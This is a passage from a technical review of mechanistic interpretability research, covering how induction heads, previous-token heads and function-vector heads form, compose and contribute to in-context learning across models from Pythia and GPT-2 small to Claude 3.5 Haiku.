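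More complicated circuits seem to follow a similar schedule. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models, using 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. The name-mover heads from the name-identification task emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models began to choose the right name.

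On the name task, larger models learned faster only up to a point. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit on how fast the necessary heads can form. They did not search for circuits in the two largest models, so they have no head-level explanation for the slower learning there.

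Every Pythia model reads 2.1 million tokens per training step, so comparing them cannot establish whether heads form after a certain number of tokens or a certain number of steps. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models on much smaller batches of 65,536 tokens. Induction appeared after 8,000 to 24,000 steps, far later than in Pythia, but after only 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens. The number of tokens therefore seems to predict the timing better than the number of steps, though the models differ in other ways that could also affect it.

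### Where the heads sit

The depth at which induction heads form varies much more across models than the point in training when they form. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models, mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs, and in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers.

Induction is the last step in a two-layer model, but a researcher who expected the same in a large model would look for induction heads in the wrong layers. The shift in the heads' position would make sense if later layers use their output, as later heads do in GPT-2 small's name circuit, but no one has shown that this is the reason for it.

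Trott found that even among runs of the same 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some and in layer 4 in others. Their position was not very consistent between model sizes either, though there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The results for position also changed with a different measure of attention to the preceding token, but the results for timing did not.

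In other model families, induction is spread over more of the layers. Bajaj and colleagues gave their four models a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. In the models that favoured this word, removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered its probability. Removing the same number of heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers had a smaller effect, so neither half contains the whole mechanism.

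*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) reports the opposite arrangement in a model with multi-head latent attention, a design that saves memory and that DeepSeek uses in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Each layer compresses the vector at each position into a shorter one, and all its heads compute their values and most of each key from this shared vector instead of from the residual stream. The rest of each key carries information about position and is computed separately.

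S and colleagues' model had 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads, and it compressed vectors of 512 numbers to 128. All five heads they classed as induction heads were in layer 12. The strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10, before the induction heads, as is usual. They suggest that the induction heads gather in one layer because keys and values both come from the same compressed vector.

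This explanation is only a conjecture. The study trained one model, with no matched standard-attention model, and used Olsson and colleagues' results for comparison. But small attention-only models with standard attention also have their induction heads in one layer, so this pattern is not unique to the new design. Each layer also compresses the residual stream separately, so there is no obvious reason why heads in two different layers could not perform induction. The five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25, and the study measured these on children's stories instead of repeated random tokens, which makes it harder to rule out other reasons for their attention.

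Composition depends more directly on whether the compression preserves the information that a previous-token head writes. At layer 12, a simple classifier could identify the current token 73% of the time from the compressed vector and 97% of the time from the full residual stream. S and colleagues did not test whether it could identify the preceding token, which is the information an induction head's keys need.

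There is even less evidence on whether heads that do the same job have similar weights in different models. The first layers that Singh and colleagues transplanted between models did the same job but wrote their results in different directions, so researchers probably can't rely on matching weights to find a head in a new model. A comparison would have to measure how heads' weights relate to each other within each model, as the composition score and the projection kernel do.

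### How the heads connect

The relation between previous-token heads and induction heads has carried over between models better than their positions have. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety group Redwood Research reports a replication in which the group's two-layer attention-only models reliably formed both kinds of head. When the researchers replaced the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the preceding token, they reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple matching rule reversed only about 65% of the corresponding increase, and another 10% when the rule could also match two tokens in a row. The previous-token head therefore behaved almost exactly as the theory describes, while the induction head did more, as the causal scrubbing experiment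 also found.

The experiment with blended keys tests whether the connection matters during training. If induction were one of several mechanisms behind the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues would have expected part of the jump to come early and the rest at the usual time. They report that the jump instead shifted together with the induction heads. These models had only one or two layers, however, and they conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, so other mechanisms could also contribute in larger models.

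Masked diffusion language models are a stronger test of the connection because the ordinary induction circuit could not work in them unchanged. These models fill in masked tokens, and each position can attend to the whole text, including later tokens. Suppose the text contains "the cat sat on the mat" twice, with the second "sat" masked. A normal induction head forms its query from the current token, but here that token is only a mask.

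Catruna and Radoi found that diffusion models solve this by composing on both sides of the attention score. In the first layer, one head writes a record of the preceding token at every position, and another writes a record of the following one. Both the mask and the visible "sat" then carry the records "cat" and "on". In the second layer, induction heads compare these records and copy "sat" to the mask. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are what a first-layer head wrote at the mask and at the visible word, the largest term in the attention score is

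$$u_i^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, u_j.$$

This is the term that an ordinary induction head hardly needs, because it involves Q-composition and K-composition at once.

Catruna and Radoi compared these diffusion models with ordinary models that had the same architecture and training data, using three training runs for each depth from one to three layers. They measured induction as the gain in log-probability of the right token when the text repeats. A single layer was not enough for induction in either kind of model. With two layers, the diffusion models gained 4.13 nats when the visible copy came first and 4.07 when it came second.

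A two-layer diffusion model gained less than the ordinary model when the only visible nearby tokens were to the left of the mask (2.23 nats compared with 3.46). The diffusion model gained 4.39 nats when nearby tokens on both sides were visible. Removing either its main previous-token head or its main next-token head lowered its score by 1.6 to 2.5 nats.

Catruna and Radoi also tested what happens when the two records conflict by giving the models two possible sources, one that matched only on the left and one that matched only on the right. The models gave the two answers almost equal probability. Removing one of the first-layer heads shifted the prediction toward the answer that the other head supported. The positions of individual heads changed between runs, but the connections were the same in all six models they analyzed. None of these models had MLPs, and the study did not test whether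 the circuit also forms in large diffusion models.

The name-identification circuit is a harder case within ordinary transformers because it has more parts that could differ. Tigges and colleagues report that its overall algorithm tended to stay the same across Pythia sizes and through most of training, even when different heads took over the steps. The heads in larger models' circuits changed less, though some changed considerably even late in training. Larger models' circuits also needed more components, so finding the right algorithm in a small model does not show how many heads carry it out in a large one.

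Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already likely by the time these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that has appeared more often. The heads follow a similar rule in both families, but its effect on the answer depends on the output of earlier heads.

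To find each circuit, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of a model's performance. They used a fast approximation to patching because there were so many checkpoints. They did not test the circuits for completeness as Wang and colleagues had, by searching for damaging removals, so the evidence that models of different sizes agree is stronger for the main steps than for the details.

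### What the heads contribute

Two models with the same heads and connections may not depend on them equally. Olsson and colleagues tested this by removing heads one at a time from their small models. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For most other heads, removal increased the measured in-context learning. Their explanation is that a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

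Olsson and colleagues kept later heads' attention patterns fixed when they removed a head, as Elhage and colleagues had done when removing virtual heads. These ablations therefore left out a previous-token head's effect on an induction head's keys, so the results provide more evidence about induction heads than about composition.

They did not remove heads from their larger models, partly because the cost grows faster than the model does. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

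| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The effect of removing a head is harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP may use two heads but work with only one of them, so removing either alone has no visible effect. Removing a head may also make an MLP work badly by shifting its input, even if the head had no meaningful role.

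"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" based its case for large models mainly on continuity. Models of every size above one layer went through the same change, so the simplest assumption was that the mechanism was the same too. The paper described one alternative as the most compelling. Larger models have more heads, so they may have room for kinds of Q- and K-composition that small models don't. If all these composing heads form at once, the others could together matter more than induction heads.

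There were already signs that heads in larger models do more than repeat text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head scored 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying on random tokens, so it counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues gave it lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type, compared with roughly 25% if its attention had been spread evenly. Models with more than 16 layers also began to have a few heads that found the right earlier token but lowered its probability.

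Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later ran the missing ablations on 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. If researchers add this summary to a run with no useful examples, the model can often still do the task.

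To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They compared the top 2% of heads on this score with the top 2% on the induction score, which is about 20 heads each in a model with 1,024. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But most function-vector heads still ranked near the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and most induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

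The two groups were therefore different but related, which complicates ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by score alone, removing function-vector heads did the most damage on 19 new tasks, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. They then removed only induction heads outside the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

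The difference between the effects of ablating induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying that model alone would have given no reason to expect the difference in larger ones. Induction scores and function-vector scores would not have predicted it either, since neither followed the same trend as the ablations.

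The two studies measured different things under the name of in-context learning, so these results do not simply overturn the earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones in ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks shown by examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used the older measure, the pattern reversed in models with at least 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads from these models did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank in larger models.

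Studies of small models still partly disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues attributed nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models to these heads. Using the older measure, Yin and Steinhardt found no clear effect from removing either induction heads or function-vector heads in their smallest models. Their models had MLPs, and when they removed induction heads, they kept those that were also strong function-vector heads. They also let later attention patterns change. Any of these factors could contribute to the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

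Yin and Steinhardt's overlap argument may also explain why Crosbie and Shutova saw large drops in performance after removing induction heads, since some of those heads could have carried function vectors too. But the tasks also differed, as Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks instead of abstract patterns.

Bajaj and colleagues tested copying from examples. They gave models lists of 14 letters, each followed by its repetition, and asked them to repeat a new list. Llama and Qwen could do this, and removing induction heads hurt their performance more than removing random heads. They did not exclude function-vector heads, so the effect may not come from induction alone. The result is still consistent with the view that induction heads remain important in larger models when the task is to reproduce a sequence in order.

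The same mechanism also had different effects in different model families. In the test with 500 words, removing 100 induction heads instead of one lowered the probability of the correct next word from 0.42% to 0.02% in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. In Llama, the probability only fell from 0.065% to 0.060%, because it was already low. The original version of Mistral tended to repeat the last word, but after instruction tuning it favoured the word that had followed it earlier. The models are similar in size, so size alone cannot explain these differences.

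Yin and Steinhardt also found that during training of the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, with the function-vector heads usually in slightly deeper layers. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as the heads developed their new role. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

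One possible reason is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another is that function-vector heads do several jobs at once, and their induction scores fall only because their attention spreads to the other jobs. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, because removing function-vector heads with little sign of induction still hurts the model's performance a lot. But it does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

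## Tracing composition through features in a large production model

Some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied seemed to have more than one role, which a circuit diagram with one label per head cannot show. A head that does several unrelated jobs is called polysemantic. Labeling each head separately can also mislead when several heads share one job and none of them can be understood alone, which researchers call attention superposition.

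*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a polysemantic head can keep its jobs separate without relying on other heads. A neuron in an MLP writes in only one direction, so its output alone doesn't show which of its meanings applies. A head can write in many directions and use different ones for different jobs. A polysemantic head is therefore not evidence of superposition, and polysemanticity and superposition need separate tests.

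### Do heads share jobs?

The main evidence for attention superposition comes from *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

Researchers trained an interpretable replacement for a single layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each of its 100,000 features detects something at one position, moves it to other positions using its own weighted mix of the heads' attention patterns, and writes the result there. They also trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head. For the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

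The unrestricted version should have some advantage, because its features can use either one head or a mix of several. The size of the gap is better evidence of superposition, but redundancy might explain part of it. In Singh and colleagues' small model, eight heads performed induction to some degree, and each made sense alone. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a moderate update towards superposition.

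They also found signs that jobs extend across layers. They compared a single dictionary of features, covering the heads in both layers 4 and 10, with a separate dictionary for each layer. The joint dictionary needed about half as many active features to reach the same error. These layers had the clearest induction heads, so the result may not be typical of other pairs.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. Toy models produce forms of superposition, but it isn't clear that real heads do. The evidence for the idea therefore comes from comparisons between stand-ins for real heads.

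The stand-in also doesn't show why a head attends where it does, because it uses the original model's attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues considered this the biggest remaining problem. They tried to rebuild the patterns from simple pairs of query and key features, but the results were not close enough to the real patterns. The reconstruction relied almost entirely on about a thousand induction features, however many features there were in total. Some of these matched on surnames or on words for directions rather than on single tokens.

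### Induction without tokens

Using features, researchers can describe a head's matching rule without listing tokens. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, plus an error. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restated the two-layer induction circuit in terms of features. If $X$ is a feature for some property of the current token, then prev($X$) means that the preceding token had this property, and say($X$) makes the model more likely to produce a token that has it.

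- The previous-token head turns $X$ into prev($X$).
- The induction head's QK circuit matches $X$ in the query with prev($X$) in the key.
- Its OV circuit turns $X$ at the attended position into say($X$).

Elhage and colleagues used tokens when they tested for matching and copying with eigenvalues, because they had no way to extract features. This works reasonably well in a small model, where each token's embedding acts as a simple feature. But in the restated circuit, $X$ can be something other than a token, such as a rhyme or a kind of name, if the model has a feature for it.

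### Splitting one attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed QK attribution, a way to see which features a head matches, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's earlier circuit diagrams of this model held the attention patterns fixed, so they could show that the model copied a name from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that name rather than another word.

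The method uses the same algebra as the expansion of a score into Q- and K-composition terms, but divides the residual stream into features instead of the outputs of earlier heads. At position $i$, the autoencoder gives

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + e_i,$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the error. Writing $x_j$ in the same way and multiplying out gives

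$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \text{terms with the bias or an error}.$$

Each term in the sum combines one feature on the query side with one on the key side. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones. The hand-built induction head on A B C A would have only one term, which pairs the query-side feature "the current token is A" with the key-side feature "the preceding token was A".

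Haiku's heads combine several matches. Given a text about visiting "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two separate matches drew attention to "Sue", roughly as in this table of made-up numbers:

| | Key: follows "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| **Query: name of an aunt or uncle** | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The four terms add up to 5.2. If the head compared only one property, the product of the two numbers on the main diagonal would equal the product of the other two, but here the products are 6 and 0.01. Kamath and colleagues found the same structure in the real scores, where the cross terms contributed little. The query's bias also interacted with general features for names, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

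A score is only useful to a researcher if they also know what the head's attention was for. For two features in neighbouring layers, Kamath and colleagues calculated how much of the connection each head carried:

$$a_s\, a_t\; v_t^T W_{OV}^h\, v_s\; A^h_{ts},$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's position to the source's. They broke the calculation into single layers because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with depth, as it does in path expansion. The price is that the effects of the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to the text under study.

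QK attribution explains a single score, but not how the head divides its attention among positions based on their scores. Researchers can also calculate the scores for the other tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

Any sum over pairs is also much easier to read when a few terms dominate. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens in Pythia, an open model. It used a related decomposition on heads from the name-identification circuit and found that fewer terms generally accounted for the scores at the end of training than at the start.

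### "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The minimal account correctly predicts the main steps. Some heads attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and add a feature at "Sally" meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because of this feature (K-composition), and copy the name.

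A previous-token head in a small model can work from position alone, but the scores of the corresponding heads in Haiku came mainly from first-name features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, though it probably matters when a text contains several titles. The later heads also matched less exactly than the minimal model would suggest, combining a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

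To test this account, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where certain heads used them to calculate attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. Part of the difficulty therefore came from other heads compensating for the change. Backup name movers complicated ablation in GPT-2 small in much the same way.

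Heads can also use matching for purposes other than copying. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together, and wrote features for plausible statements. Other heads responded when the pair did not fit, as with "red". Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of both groups changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

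Among these heads, those that respond to a fit had QK matrices with mostly positive eigenvalues, while those that respond to a mismatch had QK matrices with mostly negative eigenvalues. A measure that Elhage and colleagues used to identify induction heads therefore also helps characterise heads in a production model that do something quite different.

### Matching by rhyme and copying literally

Kamath and colleagues began with particular prompts and looked for the heads involved. Luger and colleagues instead chose a head and examined what it did across a broad sample of text. Their tool, HeadVis, displays a head's attention patterns and uses feature attribution to explain where the head attends and what it writes. They used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

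One head performs induction on rhyme. In a poem with lines ending in "dream" and "gleam", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so matching identical tokens would find nothing. The largest term in the attention score combines a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would.

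Only the matching is fuzzy. The large model has the same division between QK and OV circuits as the small models, and it also needs earlier heads. A line break has no sound of its own, so information about the sound of "dream" can have reached it only through attention in an earlier layer. Luger and colleagues did not trace which heads moved it there.

They found other fuzzy induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same place in two lists. Induction heads in early layers tended to copy literally, while the fuzzier ones were in the middle layers. Olsson and colleagues had already seen fuzzy matching in a head that matched lines by type. Feature attribution also shows which property the head matches.

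This makes the induction score less useful in a large model. The score counts only matches between identical tokens, so it can miss a head that matches by rhyme.

### One head with three jobs, and one that is harder to count

Another of the four heads was already known from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The study found that the model represents the number of characters along curved paths in its internal space, which attention heads then transform. The head, in an early layer, attends from a line break to the previous one and computes the line's width using information from character-counting heads in the layer before.

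On ordinary text, this head has two other behaviours. When the model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", the head attends from the second token to the first. It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". When Luger and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot. Together, these behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

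In the minimal account, previous-token heads and induction heads each have one main job, so this head is an exception. But it still composes with earlier heads in one of its jobs, so the exception doesn't refute the idea of composition. A researcher who studied only line breaks could describe that composition correctly and still be wrong about the head as a whole. The account of GPT-2 small's name circuit carries the same risk because it is based on a narrow set of sentences.

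Even the simple rule for years had an exception. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 in the same way. The researchers found this limit by trying each year in the same sentence. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had suggested it.

Another head, which helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, is harder to assess. Kamath and colleagues showed that it attends to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature. On ordinary text, it also attends to other material that the model is about to repeat, such as the speaker in a dialogue. Its activity forms one continuous cloud with no clusters. The features involved differ between uses, but the head's key weights map many of them close together. Its OV circuit always copies what the head attends to.

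Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single, very general job, but they aren't fully convinced. Without a precise description of that job, they can't check whether each new example fits it. How many jobs researchers count for a head therefore depends partly on how general a description they accept.

### A Zambian feature on the word "a"

The clearest case of composition in the study involves a head that attends mainly between places and people. Each test sentence names five cities and ends with a country that contains four of them. In 98% of 185 such sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01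 for countries and cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends away from matches, whereas an induction head attends to them.

On real text, the head's attention was often hard to explain. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put 0.87 of its attention in this head on the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. The largest term in the QK attribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so an earlier head must have put the Zambian feature there.

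Luger and colleagues looked for and found a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the passage. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys read. This is K-composition, as in a two-layer model, but the information is unrelated to the preceding token. It also explains why attention patterns can be misleading in the middle layers, where a token may hold information from elsewhere.

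To test the explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. However, the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so a typical replacement would produce about three quarters of the drop. The gap between 0.27 and 0.08 is better evidence of an effect specific to Zambia than the full drop.

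The swap also changed the later head's query and left the earlier head unchanged. The evidence for the connection itself comes from the attributions and the earlier head's weights. Patching the earlier head's output into the later head's keys, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, would test the connection more directly.

### Four heads in one model

Luger and colleagues did not choose their four heads at random. Two came from earlier studies, and the researchers describe the head with three jobs as about as clean an example as they have found. They only partly understand the head that avoids matches, and many of its real examples don't clearly fit the rule. The cases show what heads in a production model can do, but not how common each behaviour is.

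All of the production-model results also come from one developer studying one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) described Haiku as Anthropic's lightweight production model, and it is older and smaller than the leading models of 2026. These results can't show whether heads in those models compose in the same ways. People outside Anthropic can view only a selection of Haiku's heads, though the HeadVis demonstration also includes every head in Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google.

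Other groups have begun to break down attention in similar ways. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that a model writes to a token and that later determine where it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* identifies interpretable parts of the space in which queries and keys interact, including parts for semantic categories. These methods make it easier to repeat the work on other models, but they don't test whether the heads found in Haiku occur elsewhere.

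### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

Heads may be the wrong units of analysis. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) develops an alternative, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention*, which replaces an attention layer with many smaller units that each write in a single direction. Luger and colleagues object that such methods split copying, which can involve thousands of different tokens, into many separate features when it might be better to treat it as one behaviour.

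In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the model's own weights instead of training a replacement. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction, plus a small remainder. They aimed to find parts such that the model needs as few as possible on any given text, and behaves the same way when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

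They tried this on a language model with 67 million parameters and six heads in each of its four layers, far smaller than a production model. About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position.

For attention, the split gives another sum over pairs. Suppose query part $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes $u_c^h$ into the queries of head $h$, and key part $k$ reads $v_k$ and writes $u_k^h$ into its keys. The head's score is then

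$$\sum_{c,k} (v_c^T x_i)\,\big(u_c^{hT} u_k^h\big)\,(v_k^T x_j),$$

leaving out the remainder. The middle factor also depends on the distance between the two positions, because the model uses rotary position encoding. The directions $v_c$ and $v_k$ are the same for all heads in the layer, so a single pair of parts can affect several heads at once.

One head in the second layer put about 60% of its attention on the preceding token and would normally count as the previous-token head. But a single pair of parts, active on almost every token, produced attention to recent tokens in several heads of that layer. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in all of them. The heads mostly read different information from the tokens they attended to, which may let the layer carry more information than a single head could.

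Braun and colleagues give a concrete example of one QK rule shared between heads. It does not quite match the example of superposition that Luger and colleagues asked for, because the strongest of these heads was easy to recognise alone. Removing eight previous-token heads stops Pythia 1B from doing induction, and the shared rule suggests that heads removed together in this way need not each be a separate mechanism.

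Braun and colleagues also found composition between layers. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Heads in the second layer carry information about the open bracket to "v". This information then contributes, through Q-composition, to a query in the third layer that matches opening brackets. Removing either layer's attention output at "v" lowered the probability, to 0.015 for the second layer and 0.02 for the third. Both layers are therefore necessary, but the evidence that one feeds the other comes from gradients, which measure only the effects of small changes, and only on this text.

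Their tests also give a reason to distrust very small circuits. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. With only six parts active, the probability rose to 0.895. When the researchers switched some of the other parts back on in the most damaging combination, it fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test. The six parts were enough to produce the answer but left out much of what the model uses to suppress other answers.

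The full decomposition also fails this test when the test is strict enough. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, but 40.2 after 320 steps. Braun and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they don't know how much is enough. They have not yet studied virtual attention heads, so it is unknown whether V-composition looks simpler when researchers follow parts of the weights instead of whole heads.
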